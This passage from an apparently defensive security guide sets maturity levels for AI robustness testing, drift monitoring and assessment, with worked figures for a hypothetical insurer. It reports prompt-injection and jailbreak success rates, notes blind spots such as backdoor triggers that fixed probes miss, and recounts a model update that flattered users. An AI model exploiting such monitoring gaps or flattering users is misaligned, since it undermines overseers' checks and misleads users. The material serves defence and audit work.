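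The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The headline success rate can be any of three numbers:

| What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts | About 3.4% |
| Successful user sessions, which could contain many attempts | 12.7% |
| Target behaviours that somebody eventually triggered in each model | 100% |

All three are correct. A supplier would naturally quote the first, so a customer should ask for the other two.

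Indirect attacks, where the instructions arrive in outside material, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The insurer's summariser reads reports that other people wrote, so testing it only through the chat window would miss the more successful type of attack.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that weren't in the competition. Most models failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same company, so a fallback model from that company may add little protection. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently more robust.

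Model makers now publish some of their own figures. According to VentureBeat's summary, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection results by environment. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

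The same model therefore looks excellent or poor depending on the task. Even the perfect coding result, with no successful attacks, is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 1.5% if we treat it as 200 independent attempts. The safeguards helped, but a patient attacker would still succeed more than half the time.

OpenAI's results show a similar split. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when attackers typed instructions directly into the chat, and more when attacks came through tools and outside content. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

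Both companies have released newer models since these tests, so the figures above are not a sound basis for choosing a product. They are mainly useful to a deployer as a template for its own reports, which should give rates by task, by number of attempts, and with and without safeguards. A provider's results also don't transfer to an application the provider has never seen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

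### Can any level promise resistance?

A sceptic could reasonably say that a maturity ladder for robustness makes no sense. Adaptive attackers beat all 12 defences, and participants in the competition eventually broke every model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes real progress, which he attributes more to effort and investment than to smarter models. He adds, however, that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. OpenAI expects prompt injection to persist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). If nobody can stop these attacks, a company at "level 5 in robustness" has spent more money but is still vulnerable.

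Robustness tests can show that a defence is broken, but not that it works, so no level of a maturity model can certify that a deployment resists attacks. Customers who take a rating to mean that attacks don't succeed would be wrong at every level.

But a level can require a company to know roughly how often attacks succeed and to limit the damage from each success. Limiting the damage often reduces losses more. Suppose the insurer caps quick payments at $2,000 and an adjuster reviews a random 5% of them. A fraudster finds an attack that works every time and keeps filing claims. On average, 19 payments go out before the first review, for a loss of $38,000, assuming the adjuster recognises the fraud. Reviewing 20% instead reduces the average to four payments and $8,000. Halving the attack success rate would only have made the fraudster take longer to find the attack.

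OWASP's verification standard requires limits of this kind. For AI agents, *OWASP AISVS 1.0* (Beard) lists several, including human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools, caps on how much an agent may do in one run, and a way to shut it down.

The insurer can test these limits without finding a new attack. The testers assume an attack has worked, feed false "pay" recommendations into the payment system, and see how much money would leave before anything stopped it. This result is easier to trust than an attack success rate because it doesn't depend on the testers' skill and stays valid when somebody invents a better attack.

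Some harms can't be capped this way. Once the staff assistant has shown a colleague's medical claim to the wrong person, no later review can undo it, so the insurer should keep that data out of the assistant's reach. If a use of AI needs access that would make even one successful attack intolerable, a low measured success rate isn't a good enough reason to go ahead. Even if all 3,000 attempts in a test fail, an attacker could still have up to a one in ten chance of succeeding within 100 tries.

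### What SANS and OWASP require

The SANS Institute questionnaire rates how much testing a company does. A company scores 2 if it includes AI systems in ordinary security tests but doesn't test them deeply. A score of 3 requires basic imitation of attackers and defences mapped to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. A score of 4 requires a dedicated team for attacking AI, automated attacks whenever developers prepare a release, and coverage of ATLAS for every stage of an attack. A score of 5 requires continuous testing and automatic detection of new attack techniques.

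None of these stages requires an attack success rate or a pass threshold. A company could run automated attacks on every release, ignore the results and still appear to meet much of stage 4. Covering every technique in a catalogue is also weak evidence that testers adapted their attacks, because they can tick off each technique after one weak attempt.

OWASP's requirements apply to a single system. The levels in this table are assurance levels, and the chapter 11 items follow the March 2026 draft.

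| Assurance level | Testing requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pass and fail thresholds before deployment; a version-controlled set of attacks for every model update; known attack techniques for high-risk functions |
| 2 | Tests of tools, memory and guardrails; automatic flags when harmful answers rise past a threshold; retests of compressed models |
| 3 | Adaptive attacks designed to defeat the deployed defences; checks for test awareness; an automatic block on any release that fails |

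Only people the company has named in advance can override the automatic block, and they must give a written business reason. An assessor should count the overrides, because the block has little effect if the same manager has overridden it nine times in ten releases.

OWASP leaves adaptive attacks until level 3, which is too late for a system like the claims model. The insurer tests that model at assurance level 2, where it could pass after being tested only against known attacks, even though a fraudster could make money by finding a new one. A mid-sized company can afford a few days of adaptive testing by two people and should include it in its standard for any high-risk system.

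The wording at level 3 is also flawed. It requires adaptive tests "to confirm no measurable robustness loss across releases", but a small test can't measure a small loss. A deployer that makes 30 attempts per release will hardly ever detect one, so it will meet the requirement more easily than a deployer that makes 3,000. The deployer should state in advance the smallest loss the test must be able to detect.

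The maturity levels below combine the SANS and OWASP requirements, the research on adaptive attacks and the general rule for levels. They are not a published standard. Each level adds to the ones before it. From level 4 onward, organizations should name the attacker that each claim covers.

| Level | Self-hosted | PaaS | API/SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | No attacks on AI systems | No attacks on AI applications | No tests, and no questions to the provider about its own |
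| 2, Repeatable | Staff try known attacks by hand on the models they know about. **Evidence:** dated notes of attempts, versions and results | Staff try known attacks by hand on their own applications, within the provider's terms. **Evidence:** dated notes and a copy of the terms | Staff try realistic misuse of known services, within the terms, and ask for the provider's test results. **Evidence:** dated notes and replies |
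| 3, Defined | A standard requires harmful results, attempts and thresholds before each test, adaptive attacks on high-risk systems, and a retest after any change, including compression. **Evidence:** the standard, dated thresholds, and reports for every deployment | As for self-hosted, for the whole application. The provider supplies results for the model version in use. **Evidence:** the standard, reports, written permissions and provider results | A standard requires tests of every use the terms allow and provider results for the rest. A named person approves any service that lacks them. **Evidence:** the standard, reports, provider results and signed exceptions |
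| 4, Capable | Software blocks releases that haven't passed. Staff report success rates with the number of attempts and highest plausible rate, and test the limits on damage. **Evidence:** a blocked release, the override log, rate history and damage test results | As for self-hosted, for changes the deployer controls. The provider gives enough notice to test new model versions before use. **Evidence:** a blocked release, the override log, rate history, damage test results and change notices | As for PaaS, where the provider offers dated versions; otherwise the level stays at 3. **Evidence:** a blocked version change, rate history and damage test results |
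| 5, Efficient | Automated adaptive attacks run continuously, and outside testers attack on a schedule. Staff revise attacks, thresholds and damage limits after incidents and new research. **Evidence:** attack logs, outside reports and dated revisions | As for self-hosted, where the terms allow continuous attacks; otherwise the level stays at 4. **Evidence:** attack logs, written permission, outside reports and dated revisions | As for PaaS, with new provider results after each model change. **Evidence:** attack logs, written permission, provider results and dated revisions |

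## Drift monitoring at each level

After the insurer's claims model passes its tests, at least four kinds of change can make the results outdated. People call all of them "drift", but a check that catches one can miss the others.

### Four kinds of drift

Data scientists usually use "drift" to mean a change in the inputs or in what counts as a right answer. IBM uses "data drift" for live data that no longer resembles the training data, and "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between the inputs and whatever the model predicts. After a hailstorm, the claims model might see five times as many dented roofs as usual, which is data drift. Concept drift occurs if a fraud ring learns to copy an honest garage's invoices, so that an invoice that deserved quick payment in March may need an adjuster in June. The model's recommendations then get worse even though nobody has changed it.

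The system itself can also change if someone alters the model, its serving stack (the software and hardware that run it), or settings such as its standing instructions and filters.

| What changes | Example at the insurer | Best signal | When it matters for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More invoices contain hidden text | Guardrail alerts and refusal rates in live traffic | When an attacker is causing it |
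| Relation between inputs and right answers | Fraudsters copy honest invoices | Adjusters' reviews of a random sample of quick payments | When the model helps to detect fraud or attacks |
| Model or serving stack | A host compresses the summariser's model | Answers to fixed probes sent straight to the model | Almost always, because earlier attack tests may no longer apply |
| Settings around the model | An engineer loosens a filter | Answers to fixed probes sent through the whole application; changes in tool use | Almost always, because one edit can remove a protection |

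A probe is a test question with a fixed wording and a fixed rule for passing. Because probes stay the same, they help identify the cause of drift. If refusals double in live traffic but the probe results don't change, the inputs have probably changed. If both change, the model or its settings are the more likely cause. The insurer can then send the same probes directly to the model, bypassing the application. If only the application's answers have changed, the insurer should check the instructions, filters and tools first.

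Probes can't reveal concept drift because the insurer set the correct answers to them at approval. To detect it, the insurer has to compare the model's recommendations with what later turned out to be true, which can take months if a claim needs a fraud investigation. The random reviews of quick payments give an earlier but rougher signal.

### From baseline to rollback

The insurer should record a behaviour baseline when it approves a model. The baseline contains the probes, their pass rules, the results of repeated runs, and the exact versions of the model, instructions, filters and serving software. For the claims model, the probes could include ordinary claims, claims that must go to an adjuster, and some attacks from earlier robustness tests. The baseline should also include normal rates of refusals, guardrail alerts and tool calls in live traffic.

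One day of data isn't enough to set a baseline for those rates. FINOS recommends collecting data for a sufficient period under normal conditions. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* also recommends accounting for seasonal trends and the difference between peak and quiet periods. An insurer that measured guardrail alerts only in July might mistake a rise in alerts during the first winter storm for an attack.

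Drift monitoring needs logs to support it. Chapter 12 of OWASP's verification standard covers monitoring, logging and anomaly detection. An earlier draft of the chapter, translated into Japanese as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, requires logs at assurance level 1 to record the model version, the version of the standing instructions and the outcome of safety filters. By default, the logs must leave out the text of prompts and answers.

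That default protects customers but makes a change in behaviour harder to investigate. An engineer can see that refusals rose on Tuesday but can't read the refused requests. Probes that use made-up insurance claims avoid this problem, because the insurer can keep the full answers.

When an alert arrives, the investigator should run a larger set of probes, check the provider's notices and compare versions in the log. Rerunning a small set is not enough, because a model that has become slightly worse will often pass the second time. If the change is real, the insurer either returns to the approved version or tests and approves the new one. FINOS requires re-approval whenever the provider's underlying model version changes. If the old version is no longer available, the insurer may have to use its approved fallback or send every claim to an adjuster until the tests are finished.

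### Setting an alert limit

Suppose the insurer sends 400 probes a day to the claims model, and the approved version passes an average of 380, or 95%. If the probes are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of the usual day-to-day variation, is √(400 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 4.36 passes. A common alert limit is three standard deviations below the average. Here that is 366.9 passes, or about 91.7%, so a result of 366 or fewer raises an alert.

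An unchanged model has a 0.207% chance of scoring 366 or fewer, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, so it would cause a false alarm about once every 483 days. The usual textbook figure for this limit, 0.135%, is lower because it comes from the normal curve, which slightly underestimates how often such low scores occur at a pass rate this high.

| True pass rate | Average passes | Chance of an alert each day | Average wait for an alert |
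|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (unchanged) | 380 | 0.2% | 483 days |
| 94% | 376 | 2.7% | 37 days |
| 92% | 368 | 38% | 2.6 days |
| 90% | 360 | 86% | 1.2 days |

At 92%, the average day still falls just above the limit, and there is a 3% chance that a whole week passes without an alert. The table also shows that a model at 92% would pass a quick rerun 62% of the time, so a rerun proves little. A run of 2,000 new probes would be much more decisive. The insurer would expect 1,900 passes from a model at 95% and 1,840 from one at 92%, and a cutoff of 1,870 would misclassify either model less than 1% of the time.

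The daily limit is poor at catching small declines because it judges each day's result separately. A cumulative test, often called CUSUM, keeps a running total. Each day the insurer adds the number of failed probes minus 22, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alert if it reaches 22. An unchanged model fails 20 probes a day on average, so its total keeps falling back to zero. At a 94% pass rate it fails 24, and the total grows by about two a day. This test would catch that decline in roughly 11 days instead of 37, with about the same rate of false alarms. It would take about three days to catch a sudden fall to 92%, so the insurer loses little by using it.

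The baseline must stay fixed for this to work. If the insurer recalculates it every month, a model that loses half a percentage point a month could be six points worse after a year without ever looking unusual.

These figures assume that every probe is equally likely to pass and that the results are independent. Neither assumption quite holds when the insurer repeats the same 400 questions. Suppose 360 of them always pass and the other 40 pass half the time. The average is still 380, but the standard deviation is only 3.2, so a limit of 366 is more lenient than necessary and the insurer could use 370.

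Shared causes, by contrast, increase the variation. Probes sent together may pass or fail together because they reach the same server or run during the same heavy traffic. A correlation of just 0.01 between each pair of probes would raise the standard deviation to 9.7, and an unchanged model would then set off the alarm on about 8% of days. The insurer should therefore run the probes for several weeks on the approved version and base the limit on the variation it sees, using the formula only as a first guess.

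### Hosted models that changed

An early study of changing behaviour, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in 2023, compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that those versions were explicitly different. The 2023 study therefore supports retesting after an upgrade, but isn't evidence that a model changes while its version name stays the same.

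OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT better shows what probes should cover. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April and started a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

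OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation before release specifically measured flattery. A deployer watching user ratings could have concluded that its assistant had improved. The insurer could test its staff assistant with probes in which an employee confidently states the wrong policy rule, and check whether the assistant agrees.

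Faults in the serving stack can be harder to notice because they may affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software drop the most likely next word.

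A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would affect about three of the 400 probes. Even if all three failed, the insurer would see around 377 passes instead of 380, which is far from its alert limit. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 64 probes would reach the wrong servers, and if half of those failed, the alert would almost certainly go off.

The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. A deployer that sent all its probes in one session might have missed the fault, so it should use separate sessions and spread them over the day. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so complaints from customers on one platform, or the lack of them, would have been a poor guide to the other.

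Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), customers learned on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, that the company had identified the causes.

In spring 2026, the changes were in the settings around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three causes:

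- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of its code.

None of this affected the API, so probes sent straight to the model would have found nothing. Probes in fresh sessions would also have missed the second fault. Anthropic tested the instruction for weeks before release without finding a problem. Only a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one test.

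An outside observer found a useful signal in Claude's tool use. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it towards editing first (InfoQ, 2026). The company's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those Laurenzo found. For the insurer, a similar warning might be a claims model that starts recommending payment without looking up the customer's earlier claims.

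Some changes are direct security incidents. Chauvin and colleagues list three occasions in 2025 when modified standing instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

Provider notices help, but the first one may contain very little detail. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI reported degraded performance in three parts of its API under the title *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The first notice described only "a potential issue", which could mean slower answers, errors or worse answers. A customer with a baseline could run its probes immediately instead of waiting for the next update.

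### Detecting a change through an API

Running 400 realistic probes a day is affordable for one important system. With 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per probe, at $3 and $12 per million tokens, it costs about $2.16 a day, or $790 a year. Running them every hour would cost 24 times as much, so researchers have looked for much cheaper tests that detect any change in a model, whether or not it affects the deployer's work.

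The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It uses the log probabilities that some APIs return, which show how likely each possible token was under the model. These vary slightly with other customers' traffic and the processor used, so the test averages them over several requests and compares the result with an earlier set. It then shuffles the two sets together many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a large difference.

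This worked very well in trials on altered open-weight models, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by using prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, at the lowest randomness setting.
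2. Keep prompts that produce more than one answer, since two words must be nearly tied for first place.
3. Sample five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers.
4. Later, send each one three times and compare the mix.

Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so the model returns the same word every time. The test needs several prompts because three draws from an even tie will all match a quarter of the time by chance. With five prompts, this would happen on all of them only about once in 1,000 runs.

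The costs in this table are for hourly testing at GPT-4.1's prices. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | What it needs | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied prompts | Ordinary text output | 0.90 | $2.20 |
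| 100 algebra questions | Ordinary text output | 0.878 | $332 |
| The Model Equality Testing comparison of whole answers | Ordinary text output | 0.670 | $146 |

The second row comes from a slightly different set of models and changes, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. But the gap in cost is too large to be due to the test set.

Both cheap methods also found apparent changes in commercial services. The log probability test flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints over more than four months. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. When the researchers contacted providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The test with nearly tied prompts found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice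 from Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

A deployer using a test with an accuracy of 0.9 still has to choose its own alert limit. Even with a 1% false alarm rate, an hourly test would raise about 88 false alarms a year. The log probability study's live monitoring counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Because that rule compares one day with the next, it suits sudden replacements but could miss a gradual decline.

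Neither method works on some endpoints. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found nearly tied prompts on 78%, and the method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Both methods also test only the start of the answer. They could miss a host making the model stop earlier, for example, because the first word might not change.

*You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples that developers can collect on different dates. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The method can also detect output changes caused by subtle prompt injection, so it is useful for monitoring the insurer's whole application.

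The insurer could run a change test that takes little compute every hour and the 400 probes every day. An alert from the hourly test should start an extra run of the probes, not shut the system down, because a new graphics processor can trigger an alert without making any recommendation worse.

### What monitoring misses

Fixed probes can't find behaviour that none of them triggers. Suppose a fault affects one in 10,000 claims. If the insurer drew 400 new probes at random each day, it would have about a 4% chance each day of including an affected claim, and would wait 25 days on average for the first one. If it uses the same 400 probes every day, it will probably never include one. It should keep most of the probes fixed so that it can compare results over time, and replace some regularly.

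Random replacements won't help much against a backdoor, because an attacker can choose a trigger phrase that no ordinary claim contains. Installing a backdoor alters the weights, so a sensitive change test might detect it, but Chauvin and colleagues name backdoors as a concern without testing any. For a self-hosted model, checking the hashes takes less work and is far more reliable. If the backdoor was there before approval, the baseline includes it and every later comparison will look normal.

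As in robustness testing, averages can hide a weak spot. Suppose 20 of the 400 probes test whether the summariser mentions old injuries, and it goes from passing 19 of them to passing nine. The total falls from 380 to 370, which raises no alert. A separate alert for that group, set at 15 or fewer passes, would catch the problem and raise a false alarm on about 0.26% of days. With such alerts for 20 groups, the insurer would get at least one false alarm on about 5% of days, so it should set them only for the few failures that would do the most harm.

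Probes should look like ordinary claims, because a dishonest provider could otherwise give them special treatment, as it could with substitution tests. Drift monitoring will also miss a fraudster who succeeds with one carefully written invoice, because that causes no drift.

### Requirements by level

The Cloud Security Alliance splits behaviour monitoring between two categories, so two teams may each assume the other is watching. A level 3 standard should name one person who receives the alerts and can suspend the model.

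At level 4, the company should also know how quickly its monitoring detects drift. An assessor can test this with a drill in which someone secretly points the probes at a slightly altered copy of the application. The assessor records how long the alert takes and how the company responds. A company whose dashboard shows the change would still fail if nobody acted on it.

Like the earlier tables, this one is a synthesis with cumulative levels, not a published standard. It draws on the OWASP, FINOS, AWS and Cloud Security Alliance documents and the research on change detection.

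| Level | Self-hosted | PaaS | API/SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | Nobody checks behaviour after approval | Nobody checks behaviour after approval | Nobody checks behaviour after approval |
| 2, Repeatable | Staff rerun a short list of probes by hand on known models. **Evidence:** dated answers, with model and settings versions | As for self-hosted, and staff read the provider's change and incident notices. **Evidence:** dated answers and saved notices | As for PaaS, through the product's own screen if it has no API. **Evidence:** dated answers and saved notices |
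| 3, Defined | A standard requires a fixed baseline, scheduled probes, written alert limits and a named investigator for every deployment, and reviews of real outcomes for high-risk systems. **Evidence:** the standard, baselines, run history and investigation notes | As for self-hosted, with probes sent through the whole application and an agreement on notice of changes. **Evidence:** as for self-hosted, plus the agreement and notices | As for PaaS, within the provider's terms. A named person approves any service that gives no notice of changes. **Evidence:** as for PaaS, plus signed exceptions |
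| 4, Capable | Software runs probes daily, applies daily and cumulative limits, and suspends high-risk use until somebody decides. Staff measure false alarms and detection delay. **Evidence:** alert logs, measured rates, decisions and a drill result | As for self-hosted, with a frequent change test on the endpoint where one works. **Evidence:** as for self-hosted, plus change test history | As for PaaS, where software can send probes; otherwise the level stays at 3. **Evidence:** as for PaaS |
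| 5, Efficient | Software watches live behaviour continuously and returns to the last approved version after a confirmed decline. Staff revise probes and limits after incidents and missed changes. **Evidence:** rollback logs and dated revisions | As for self-hosted, with a switch to an approved fallback if the old version is unavailable. **Evidence:** switch logs, fallback tests and dated revisions | As for PaaS, where the deployer can switch models or versions automatically; otherwise the level stays at 4. **Evidence:** as for PaaS |

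## Scoring a programme and checking the evidence

The insurer has three AI systems, and each needs a level for integrity verification, secure configuration, robustness testing and drift monitoring, which makes 12 scores. An assessor has to decide how much proof to demand for each score and whether to combine the 12 into one figure. Proof matters because government agencies and defence contractors have often rated their own security too highly when nobody checked.

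### The order of an assessment

A full assessment has eight steps:

1. List every deployment, including AI features in bought software.
2. Set a target level for each deployment, based on the harm it could cause.
3. Collect the evidence for each practice.
4. Check a sample of that evidence.
5. Score each practice in each deployment.
6. Apply caps, so that strong scores can't hide a weak one.
7. Give every gap an owner and a deadline.
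8. Set a date for the next assessment, and list the events that would bring it forward.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a rough self-assessment of about 30 minutes before the detailed work. A rough score is good enough for deciding where to look first, but it shouldn't be presented to the board as a finding.

The assessor should compare the inventory with records that other people keep, to find any deployments it leaves out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to check a provider's list of models against its training logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines. The insurer could use its cloud bills, staff expense claims and network logs.

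The insurer might set a target of 4 for the claims model, because a wrong recommendation can cost it money directly, and 3 for the document summariser. A target of 2 could be enough for the staff assistant, provided it can't reach claims data. Each target also needs a date, because an assessor can later check a goal like "reach level 4 within 12 months" but not one like "improve AI monitoring".

None of these targets is level 5, in line with the Alliance's advice that most organisations should save that level for the few categories that matter most to their own use of AI. Suppose level 5 drift monitoring would cost the insurer an extra $150,000 a year and cut the time to detect a fault from a day to an hour. If the claims model has two faults a year and each costs $10,000 a day, faster detection saves about $19,000 a year, so the insurer would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

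For each level, Cycode recommends naming a record that would prove it and a person who can produce that record within one business day. If there is no such record, the score stays blank. The one-day limit is useful because it leaves little time to create records just for the assessor. One day should be enough even for a provider's audit report, because the insurer should already have a copy.

The assessor has to choose a large enough sample. Suppose a larger company has 40 endpoints, and four of them lack the records that its claimed level requires. If the assessor checks five endpoints at random, there is a 57% chance of finding none of those four. With ten endpoints the chance is 30%, and with 20 it is about 5%. If software can check all 40, the assessor has no reason to sample.

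The insurer has only three deployments, so the assessor can look at all of them and sample the records within each. For drift monitoring, the assessor could pick ten dates and ask for the probe results from those days. The assessor should pick the dates, because staff would understandably pick days when everything worked.

When the insurer repairs a gap, somebody should repeat the test that found it, because a closed ticket shows only that an engineer considered the work finished. Under the Alliance's guidelines, auditors should confirm that a provider has retested a model after fixing it, using attacks where relevant.

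### Caps on the score

The SANS Institute questionnaire has three rules that limit a score:

- A capability without documented evidence scores no more than 2.
- The overall stage can't be more than one above the stage for the Govern pillar.
- The overall stage can't be more than one above the lowest pillar score.

A company that scores 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern averages 4 with equal weights, but the caps limit it to stage 3. SANS gives governance its own rule because it thinks the other two pillars depend on policy and oversight. The rule adds almost nothing, because the lowest pillar score is never above the Govern score. A company that meets the third rule will therefore also meet the second, apart from possible differences in rounding.

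The evidence cap is fairly lenient, since a team that says it checks its models but keeps no notes could still score 2. Under the level tables for the four practices, that team would score 1, because level 2 requires dated records. The stricter rule is better when customers or a board will rely on the score, because they can't tell whether undocumented work was done.

According to SANS Institute (2026), a 30-person company with good evidence that it meets stage 2 is more secure than an enterprise that claims stage 3 without documents. SANS offers no data for that comparison. The enterprise might well have better security that it failed to write down, but nobody could rely on its claim.

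Allowing one level above the lowest score is also a compromise. Australia's Essential Eight is stricter, because it effectively sets an organisation's overall level at its lowest score. A cap of two levels above the lowest score would hardly ever change the result.

### The insurer's scores

Suppose the assessor gives the insurer these scores:

| Deployment | Target | Integrity verification | Secure configuration | Robustness testing | Drift monitoring |
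|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims model (self-hosted) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Document summariser (PaaS) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Staff assistant (API/SaaS) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The 12 scores add up to 36, so the average is 3.0. The lowest score is 1. If the insurer borrows the SANS idea and caps the average at one above the lowest score, its overall level is 2.

The average is the worst of these figures to report. It treats every step between levels as equal, although the scale is only ordinal. The insurer could raise its average to 3.08 by testing the staff assistant for the first time, or by moving the summariser's integrity verification from 4 to 5. A board that saw only the average couldn't tell which the insurer had done.

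Reporting the lowest score makes the weakness obvious, but it leaves out everything else. The insurer's lowest score would also be 1 if it had never done any AI security work.

The capped score of 2 is a reasonable warning, but it can rise for the wrong reason. If staff spend an afternoon testing the assistant and keep proper notes, its robustness score rises to 2. The cap then rises to 3, and so does the insurer's overall level, even though the claims model, which can do the most damage, is no safer.

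The full table is more useful than any of these figures because the board can compare each score with its target. The claims model is below target on configuration, robustness testing and drift monitoring, and the staff assistant is below target on robustness testing. The summariser is above target on two practices, so the insurer could move some of the effort spent on those to the claims model.

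If the board insists on one line, the insurer could report "four of 12 scores below target, three of them for the claims model". A customer who asks how the insurer protects claims decisions should get the rows for the claims model and the summariser, because an average that includes the staff assistant would be of little use to them.

### Evidence that would change two scores

The claims model scores 4 for integrity verification because the insurer's platform is supposed to reject any altered file. The assessor tests this with a slightly altered copy of the weights. If the platform rejects the file, the score stands.

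If an engineer can start the server with the check turned off, the platform doesn't enforce it, and the score falls to 3. If the altered file loads while the check is on, the check doesn't work, and the score should be no higher than 2 until somebody fixes it, however good the written standard is.

To score 5, the insurer would need continuous checks, dated records of how it changed them after failures or new attacks, and hardware attestation if it classes the model as high-risk. A longer policy document wouldn't raise the score.

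The staff assistant scores 1 for robustness testing because nobody has tested it or asked the model maker for its test results. The insurer could reach 2 with dated notes from a few hours of testing the assistant with realistic misuse, a copy of the terms that allowed the testing, and the maker's reply to a request for its results. The notes are needed because a manager's memory of informal testing isn't enough.

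The maker's published system card wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't cover the insurer's own application. To score a 3, the insurer would also need a written standard that requires tests of every use the terms allow, along with the maker's results for the version in use.

### What happened when auditors checked

Australian government agencies rate their own cyber security, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has checked some of their ratings against the evidence. In 2017–18, ANAO found that two of three agencies had rated themselves accurately. In a later audit, it found that two of three agencies were wrong to say they had fully carried out at least one of four compulsory measures. One of the two, the Attorney-General's Department, ran the self-assessment scheme and had overrated its own patching of operating systems.

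ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* describes a review of 18 agencies in 2020–21. Five claimed to have reached "Managing", the third of four levels and the one the government required. Only one of the five had appropriate evidence. The next year, ANAO reviewed 19 agencies. Two claimed the level, and both could support the claim.

| Audit or review | Self-assessments checked | Accurate or supported by evidence |
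|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 audit | 3 | 2 |
| 2020–21 audit | 3 | 1 |
| 2020–21 review | 5 | 1 |
| 2021–22 review | 2 | 2 |

That makes six out of 13. The total is only a rough guide, because the same agency may appear more than once and the auditors didn't check the same claim each time. A claim without evidence may still be true.

Errors can come from differing interpretations of the requirements as well as from optimism. In the review of 18 agencies, some had met the requirements but reported that they hadn't, and said they had interpreted them differently from the auditors. iTnews' *Fed agencies cop mass fail in core systems cyber review* reports the same explanation from four agencies that had rated themselves incorrectly in an earlier review. The 2017–18 audit also warned that flaws in the Essential Eight's maturity model could lead agencies to accidentally overstate their compliance. This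 is a good reason to write each AI requirement as a test with a clear result, especially while the wording of the maturity models is new.

ANAO's *Cyber Security* describes several agencies that wrote policies and procedures instead of carrying out the measures. An insurer could make the same mistake at level 3 by writing a good standard that no team follows. Most agencies in the reviews also rated their IT environment as a whole, without specifically checking the controls on their finance and personnel systems. A company that gives all its AI a single score could similarly miss a weak claims model.

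Testing does seem to make ratings better supported, though not necessarily higher. In 2026, auditors examined the department that runs the Australian parliament's computer network. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that the department had limited evidence for its earlier self-assessments, but had tested its controls for the one in 2024–25. The department still fell short on seven of the eight measures, and its inventories were out of date.

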